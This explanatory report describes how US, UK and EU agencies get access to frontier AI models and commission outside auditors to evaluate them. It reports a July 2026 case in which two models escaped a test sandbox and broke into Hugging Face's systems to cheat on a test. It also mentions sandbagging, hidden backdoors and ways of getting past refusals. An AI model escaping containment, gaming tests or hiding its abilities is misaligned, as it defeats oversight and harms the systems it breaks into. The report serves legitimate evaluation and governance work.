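# How independent auditors help governments assess the security of AI systems

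## Who assesses AI systems for governments, and why they need outsiders

Assessing the security of an AI system means finding out whether it could help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon, whether it acts outside its instructions, and whether someone could steal it. Several governments have set up agencies to do this since 2023. The agencies focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold most of the information about their models. The agencies are small and use outside auditors for much of the technical work. These auditors are expert bodies that are part of neither the developer nor the agency.

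Suppose a developer gives a government agency a model it plans to release in three weeks. Before then, the agency's officials have to tell ministers whether the model makes serious cyberattacks easier. The developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and which protections it will switch on at release. It knows less about likely attackers and targets, such as which criminal groups are active and which hospitals still run vulnerable software. The agency can get some of that information from the intelligence services, but it has had the model for only a day and has never seen the training records. An outside auditor has no access to the state's or the company's secrets, but its staff have tested models from several developers and know how easily a test understates what a model can do when testers give it poor tools or too few attempts.

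Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days to test OpenAI's model Astra before its release. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

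### The basic terms

In the cyberattack case, the testers begin with a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. For example, a criminal group of average skill might want to extort money from a hospital. It would have to find a flaw in the hospital's systems, write code to exploit it, spread through the network and encrypt the files. For each step, the testers ask what the AI model adds to what the group could already do.

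They then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They might put the model in a simulated hospital network and record how many steps of the attack it completes. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorised actions, such as trained refusals or filters that block certain requests. To test them, the agency can commission red teaming, in which experts play the attacker and look for weaknesses. A model may well be able to carry out the attack but refuse to, and ministers will then want to know how much effort it takes to get past the refusal.

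An audit is wider than an evaluation. It verifies a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and may include evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a model or the organisation that operates it. An audit in this sense does both, and relies on information that the developer does not publish. If a developer claims that its filter blocks nearly all requests for attack code, an auditor can check the figure. The auditor can also ask whether the company followed its own release policy, and which employees can copy the model, which testing the model would not reveal.

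### What "AI security" covers

The danger in the example is cyber misuse, in which someone uses a model to find flaws in software or break into systems. Chemical and biological misuse is a similar danger, in which a model might give an attacker the expert knowledge they lack to make weapons.

The danger can also come from the model itself, when it acts outside its instructions. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A threat model that covers only human misuse would have missed this case.

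The last risk is that someone steals or tampers with the models. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's filters and try to train away its refusals. Brundage and colleagues group the risks similarly, into misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but they add a category for social harms such as addiction to AI. That category is closer to consumer protection than to security.

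### The public agencies

CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The department founded it as the AI Safety Institute after a directive from President Biden in late 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, including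 for hidden back doors.

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts that at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its UK counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK budget at almost six times CAISI's. Transformer's estimate seems to include a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funds for the year to about $15 million. The UK body also has more than three times as many staff, by Transformer's count. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, told a House hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million.

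That UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it grew out of an April 2023 taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November after the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, and took its present name in early 2025. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. UK AISI is a research organisation without direct regulatory powers. Its staff test leading models before and after release, and its research covers topics from cyber misuse and safeguards to whether models could evade human control. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority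 access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government promised it an additional £120 million in the budget of October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The EU AI Office differs from both because it is a regulator. The European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it inside its directorate for communication networks and technology (European Commission, 2024). The Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models and to back those demands with fines. Its list of dangers to watch for is longer than the American one. These dangers include nuclear and radiological incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes,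 illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others are lawyers, economists or administrators, and some of the Office's units exist to promote AI. In July 2026, Stan put the staff of the unit that supervises frontier models at 36. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives a similar estimate and puts the number needed for the job at probably more than 150.

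### The outside auditors

These agencies can draw help from only a small number of organisations. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen worldwide.

Some outside assessors are research bodies that study the behaviour of models in general. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tests how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception, such as a model hiding its actions from the people who supervise it. Others specialise in one field. SecureBio's staff know biology, so they can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. Security firms have similar expertise in hacking. Irregular, for instance, tests how well models attack simulated computer systems.

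Consultancies are the newest entrants to the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Accenture has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. A large consultancy can put many people on a job and has long experience of checking whether an organisation follows its own procedures. It is much less clear whether it can judge a model's ability to design a pathogen, and it would probably have to bring in a specialist to do so.

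Auditors do much of this work at a developer's invitation, with no government agency involved. Governments commission assessments separately, often from the same organisations.

### What outsiders do for an agency

An agency can pay outsiders to build its tests. The EU AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help in six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Under the tender wording reproduced in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, contractors first hold workshops with the Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds. These then guide the development of new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. It makes sense to set the thresholds first, so that nobody can change them after seeing a model's score. Keeping the tools private matters because a developer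 that has seen the questions can train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and a good score then means little.

Two governments have given SecureBio this sort of work. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the AI Office, after an earlier award from CAISI. It belongs to a consortium, led by the research non-profit FAR.AI, that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

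Outsiders can also run the tests. Under the same contract, FAR.AI will deliver assessments of frontier models along with the threat models and benchmarks, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Running a test takes judgement because the testers choose the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning they use to try to bring out a model's full capability. A model that fails to break into a network with ten minutes and no tools might succeed with a day and good hacking software, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model.

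The agency often needs a reason to trust existing tests more than it needs a new one. Developers usually publish some results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR found that they can give few details about how they obtained those results. An outside auditor with access to the records can read the full transcripts, check how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on, and repeat a sample of the tests. The Commission has begun to ask for evidence that would support such checks. Virkkunen said in October 2026 that it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidelines for conducting an external evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

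The remaining service is investigating incidents. Investigators use logs to reconstruct what the model did and which controls failed, then assess whether the same thing could happen at another company. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the developer whose models did the damage also holds the records of what the models did beforehand, which is a good reason to have an outsider examine them. Governments may come to do more of this work themselves. The UK budget of October 2026 included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

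### Why agencies use them, and what they risk

People who can do this work are scarce and expensive. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the House science committee that the government has difficulty recruiting testing experts because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty". Dagens PS reported that the EU has the same problem because its fixed pay scales compete poorly with AI salaries.

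An agency with two weeks to judge a model also lacks the time to hire a virologist and a specialist in industrial control systems, whereas an auditor may already have both on its staff. This helps only if the contract is already in place, because public tenders are slow. Some knowledge also comes only from working across companies. Auditors who see several developers can compare their practices and bring a good safeguard from one to another, as Brundage and colleagues argue.

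Brundage and colleagues support their case for outside scrutiny by citing safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found in models before release and that the developers then fixed. This is a fair argument for testing by someone other than the developer, but a weaker one for private auditors, since both testers are public bodies. Several of the paper's many co-authors also work for organisations that could do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research.

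The main argument against relying on outsiders is that the agency may lose the ability to judge the work it buys. Suppose a contractor reports that a model could not complete the attack on the simulated hospital. The model may be incapable of it, or the contractor may have done the elicitation badly. Officials who have run such tests will ask to see the failed attempts and notice if the model ran out of time, but those who have only read reports cannot tell which explanation is right. They will find it just as hard to write a sensible specification for the next contract. The agency's expertise also tends to keep declining, because skilled testers prefer to work where the testing happens.

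Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, raised a related worry with AP: if the largest companies run their own evaluations and hire their own evaluators, it becomes unclear what government testing is for. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. This is limited evidence, since CAISI may have passed on findings that nobody published, but the difference is what one would expect if results depend on having enough skilled staff.

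An agency does not have to do all of this work itself. UK AISI also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants, and has enough technical staff to check the results. The EU AI Office is more stretched, since its roughly three dozen specialists have to supervise both the developers and the contractors.

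## How agencies gain access to models and commission outside experts

An agency cannot test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access. American and British agencies need the developer's agreement, while the European Commission has had the power to order access only since August 2026. All three also bring in outside experts, though in different ways.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

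CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Five large American developers, not including Meta, were now giving CAISI early access.

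Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do research with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a reduced-safeguard model for this work, a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. If a model refuses to attack a test network, evaluators learn little about whether it could. NIST did not break down the 40 evaluations by model or type of risk. Some may have been full assessments and others a few days' work on one skill, so the number is weak evidence of how thoroughly CAISI tests.

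CAISI can also draw on experts from several government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). These experts may take part in evaluations, and they regularly give feedback. For example, CAISI's own staff may be unable to judge whether a model's answer to a question about the design of a nuclear device is right, and the people who can judge it may have to keep their reasons secret. The agreements allow for this by permitting testing in classified environments.

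CAISI has no permanent basis in law. By May 2026, members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed, Tom's Hardware reported. It has also changed leaders often. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the directorship after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since filled in, according to AP. Voluntary agreements depend on trust between the people who carry them out, which is hard to build when leaders change this often.

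Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can face pressure to cooperate even when cooperation is voluntary. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons. Lawsuits over the dispute were still open when CAISI announced the renegotiated agreements. A company in such a dispute has a strong reason to cooperate with the government wherever it can.

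### The executive order of June 2026

The day before CAISI's announcement, news reports suggested that the administration might require a government review of models before release, and linked the idea to Anthropic's Mythos model. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary review instead. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

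The government first has to decide which models the review applies to. Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War.

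CAISI has only a small role in this process. Its parent, the Commerce Department, is among those consulted on the design of the process, and was added late, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Commerce is not on the order's list of those whom the NSA director consults about a particular model. CAISI, a civilian centre that has done more than 40 evaluations, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models count.

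A developer starts by asking the government whether a model under development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these early users together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its control systems before attackers get access to the model. The general public may have to wait longer than these partners.

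The order allows the government up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 working days. A 30-day period includes about 21 working days, which is just enough, but a 14-day period would have included only ten. The order sets no minimum, however, so the period could be shorter than 30 days.

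An unreleased model is valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure, but does not specify what those requirements are. The requirement on use matters because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and a developer may want an assurance that the agency will not use a model it received for testing in those operations.

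The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but the government keeps its other powers. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini point out in WSGR Data Advisor that the president can still demand information from companies on national security grounds, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act. They also consider a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that a developer faces no penalty for staying out but may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status.

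The Wilson Sonsini lawyers expect developers to have little chance of contesting a decision. The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities or set a deadline for answering a developer's enquiry, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Some of this secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just under the threshold. The missing deadline is harder to justify, because a company that waits three weeks for an answer and then gives the government 30 days loses more than seven weeks.

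### How the order has worked in practice

The administration began to influence releases before it had finished the framework. In late June 2026, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI restricted the release. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Approving each customer closely resembles the preclearance that the order disclaims, although the administration requested it rather than required it.

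The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, meeting the order's deadline, but did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are secret, as the order intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House did not disclose when companies would begin to use the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A smaller developer that had not seen the draft therefore had no public document explaining what participation would involve.

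The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, one of its top officials said in August. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case of a review. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. It would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate those capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Altman called the review productive, but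 he has an interest in good relations with the reviewers, and outsiders cannot check what the review involved because there is no published framework. The government can have access to a model for far longer than the four business days SecureBio had with Astra.

In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which a model takes significant actions without instruction. The practices include sharing details of such incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, and having independent auditors assess developers' controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI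 incident practices*. These reports could give agencies information about models they have not tested themselves, if developers notice and disclose the problems.

### Outside experts in the American system

CAISI brings in outside experts through contracts, such as its award to SecureBio, and through partnerships. In March 2026 it began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods might let an expert test a model with secret questions without showing the questions to the developer or receiving a copy of the model.

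The June order gives outside assessors no role in deciding which models are covered. The NSA director decides, under standards that the NSA helps to set. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), this leaves no outside technical experts to catch errors. The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would keep the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

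This would make assessments more independent of developers than of the NSA. The centres depend on government sponsors, and the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them, so they might hesitate to contradict the NSA. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days. Experience with government cybersecurity projects does not guarantee that a centre can bring out a new model's full abilities, a skill specialist testing firms have developed. A centre could perhaps provide the secure premises and cleared staff and hire such a firm for that work.

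The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September have separately agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors will work for the companies, so the government cannot simply assign them its own questions.

### The United Kingdom: access by agreement

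UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model or a developer's records, so it tests models by agreement with developers. Levi and colleagues still consider its role more institutionalised than the one the American framework provides. The institute's size supports that view, as does the fact that it does not share its role with an intelligence agency, whereas CAISI does under a separate review scheme.

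The institute cannot compel developers to give it access, so it must negotiate which version of a model it gets, how long it can test it and what it may publish. In return, it offers skilled testing before attackers begin probing the model. Developers seem to benefit, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged vulnerabilities that the institute found. According to NDTV Profit, Altman has said that working with the institutes in the US, the UK and other countries will become more important as models become more capable.

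The exchange works best with companies that want to know their weaknesses. The institute has no leverage over a developer that expects a damaging result, or over a foreign company with no ties to Britain. If such a company publishes its model's weights, the institute can test the model without asking anyone, but by then criminals can use it too.

Agencies can also test models together. The British and American institutes did this in late 2024 with an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then with OpenAI's o1, before each was released. Joint tests let each team check the other's work, including whether weak elicitation made a model look less capable than it is.

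The institute has a large staff of its own and supplements it with outside experts. In 2023, the taskforce that became the institute was already working with ARC Evals (now METR) and the security firm Trail of Bits. The institute now also gives research grants, which suit open questions such as how to make safeguards hold against a determined attacker. Grant recipients choose their own approach and usually publish their findings. A contract works better if the institute wants a secret set of test questions by a certain date, because it can specify the product and require confidentiality.

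### The European Union: access by law

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that the American and British agencies lack. These powers apply to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use such a request to get the test records behind a figure in a system card.

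By October 2026, two months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had sent about ten companies the safety questions that Virkkunen described. Such questions carry the threat of a fine only if they meet the conditions of Article 91. But even an informal enquiry puts some pressure on a company, because the company knows that a formal one can follow.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can do this to check a provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, without having to show that documents were inadequate.

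For these evaluations the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. API access is enough for many tests of what a model can do, but not for examining how the model works inside. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Neither article gives the Commission a set period before release, like the 30 days in the American order, so the Office may well be testing a model that Europeans already use.

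The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI, be able to work objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A strict reading of the independence requirement could shrink an already small field, because well-known testing organisations also work with developers. The Act leaves the selection procedure and the arrangements for involving experts to an implementing act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts. The implementing act is the natural place to settle whether a developer can object to an expert who has worked for a competitor, and whether experts may keep the transcripts they need to defend their conclusions.

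The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. If the panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

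If panel members noticed that a newly released model solved laboratory problems that earlier models could not, they could ask the Commission to obtain the developer's biology test results. They could then issue an alert if the results were alarming. If an evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce it or restrict the model. British or American experts who noticed the same thing would have no comparable formal route and would have to persuade an agency or the developer to act.

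### What the EU bought in its safety tender

The AI Office needs tests ready before it opens an investigation, and it is buying them through the €9.08 million tender "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". According to the Future of Life Institute, the first five lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It makes sense to buy these once for all teams, because the Office would find it hard to compare results if each team built its own test environment.

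In the biological part of the first lot, contractors and officials begin with workshops to work out how someone could use a model to make a dangerous pathogen. They might divide the process into steps, such as obtaining the material and growing it, and ask where a person with some training would normally fail. From this they develop scenarios and thresholds. One threshold might be the level of troubleshooting skill a model would need to help that person complete a step where they would usually fail.

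To measure this skill, the contractors fit existing public tests into the framework, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio will write new ones for scenarios that existing tests don't cover. SecureBio will also compare models with human experts, since a score of 40% means little until the Office knows how well a trained virologist does on the same questions.

The Commission keeps the new tools private, but the public tests are still useful because developers publish their own results on such tests. If the Office gets a much higher score than the developer did, the developer probably used weak elicitation. A model that does far better on a public test than on a private one of similar difficulty may have been trained on the public questions.

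The tender notice, which a Lithuanian procurement site reproduces, also includes a reference procedure and a reporting template, which should make different teams' work easier to compare. The Office can order more complex evaluations on demand, such as red teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study measures a model's contribution to a task by comparing the results of a group that uses the model with those of a group that doesn't. Contractors also regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. The briefings matter because a test that the best models fail at the start of the contract may be too easy by the end.

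In FAR.AI's consortium for the first lot, SecureBio works alongside SaferAI, which specialises in governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, weapons and test engineering, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red teaming in the lot on harmful manipulation, which is unsurprising because so few organisations do this work.

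The consultancy Technopolis won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. It should therefore know the rules well, but it may be slow to notice gaps in a code it helped to prepare.

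The AI Office was advertising the coming tender by mid-2025, and Technopolis Group held its inception meeting in January 2026. The process took at least five months, while evaluators usually get two weeks or less with a new model. But the Office had contractors at work before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and both contracts run for about three years.

### Whether the budget fits the task

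If the €9.08 million were divided evenly, each lot would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years, though the actual lots may differ in size. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year with overheads, an average lot would pay for three or four people. In the first lot, six organisations would have to share that money while covering four kinds of weapon and doing tasks that range from workshops to red teaming.

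Testing every important model would strain the budget much more. Suppose the ten or so companies that received the Commission's questions each release two such models a year. Testing those 20 models for five kinds of risk would take 100 assessments. The tender provides about €3 million a year, so each assessment could cost at most €30,000 on average, which would pay for roughly ten weeks of one specialist's time. If workshops, new tests and software took half the money, five weeks would remain. An uplift study with dozens of paid participants in a supervised laboratory would probably cost many times the average.

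The sum looks reasonable for building a first set of tests and carrying out a few deep evaluations, but it is too small for outsiders to test every major model thoroughly. The Office's own small safety unit would have to do much of the routine testing. CAISI receives roughly as much in one year as the tender provides for three, although CAISI's budget pays for a whole institution. The Office could limit its spending by running cheap automated tests on every important model and saving red teaming and uplift studies for those that come close to a threshold.

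## What information an auditor needs

An agency with access to a model must still decide what else to ask for, based on what it wants to know. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the example of an image classifier to explain that an audit judges evidence against a specific claim. If the developer claims that the classifier stays accurate when pictures are noisy, the auditor can add noise to some test pictures and count the errors. But to check a claim that only 30 employees can copy a model's weights, the auditor would need access lists, login records and interviews with staff, because questioning the model would reveal nothing about who can copy them.

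The table applies this rule to four questions that agencies ask about frontier models.

| The agency's question | Least information that answers it | What the auditor cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do this? | A reduced-safeguard model, its visible reasoning, good tools and enough attempts | That a low score means the model lacks the ability, since it may have refused or had poor tools |
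| Do the safeguards hold? | The version on sale with all safeguards on, the filters' decision on each request, and a list of the products they cover | That protection found in one product extends to the others |
| Does it behave as instructed inside the company? | The most capable internal model, the permissions that staff give it, logs of its work and incident reports | That good behaviour in tests continues in real work |
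| Are its weights protected? | A list of all copies, access rights and logs, results of security tests, and staff interviews | Anything about theft, because testing the model does not test the systems that store it |

An agency that asks about behaviour inside a company can easily examine the wrong model. Developers run internal models that may be more capable than anything they sell or have wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit finds a company's flagship product well controlled and misses a riskier system elsewhere. The finding is true of the flagship product, but it misleads anyone who applies it to the whole company.

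### Levels of access to the model

After release, anyone can test a model through its public interface, which is enough to find out what a criminal with ordinary access can do today. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such testing measures capability poorly, because safeguards hide what the model could do without them. Limits on the number of requests may also leave testers with too few results to draw statistical conclusions. If the developer gives evaluators the same access before release, they can at least find dangers while there is time to fix them.

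Evaluators need a version of the model with reduced safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. Developers can supply a version that was never trained to refuse, or let evaluators switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen requests and answers. Suppose the public version of a model completes 2 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack on a hospital, and the reduced-safeguard version completes 14. An attacker who gets past the safeguards, or steals the model, could perhaps complete 14 as well. The agency also needs the public version to test how hard the safeguards are to get past.

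Visible reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Evaluators who can read it can often tell whether the model failed at a step because it did not know how, lacked a tool, or decided not to try. This makes them less likely to mistake underperformance, deliberate or not, for the limit of the model's ability. They need the raw text rather than a summary, and the developer must not have trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

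Auditors can measure a model's abilities more precisely if they can see its output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, but a normal interface shows only the one it picked. If a model answers a multiple-choice question about virology correctly 30% of the time, auditors who ask it ten times could easily get anywhere from one to five right answers, and so misjudge its accuracy. With access to the probabilities, they can read off the 30% directly. This helps less when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the line of reasoning it happened to take. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues note, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

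Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluators choose. Refusal training can hide a capability without removing it, and fine-tuning may bring it out again. Evaluators who can fine-tune are less likely to assume that a capability is absent just because none of their prompts produced it. This matters most for models that users can fine-tune themselves, including those with published weights, and for judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The result depends on the quality of the evaluators' examples, so a failed attempt does not prove that the capability is missing.

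The deepest access is to the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. With this access, evaluators can, for example, look for internal signs that a model is lying, or alter the activations to see whether dangerous behaviour appears. Without it, they may believe a model is safe because it behaved well on every input they thought to try. A model might have a back door, a hidden behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers, and Charnock and colleagues report that methods based on questions and answers alone have proved unreliable for finding them. Evaluators can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so they do not need to take the weights away.

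The EU may give the AI Office a clear legal right to access this deep. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules specify that the "technical means" of access mentioned in the AI Act include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access a provider gives its employees. The institute welcomed the draft, partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over the Commission's powers.

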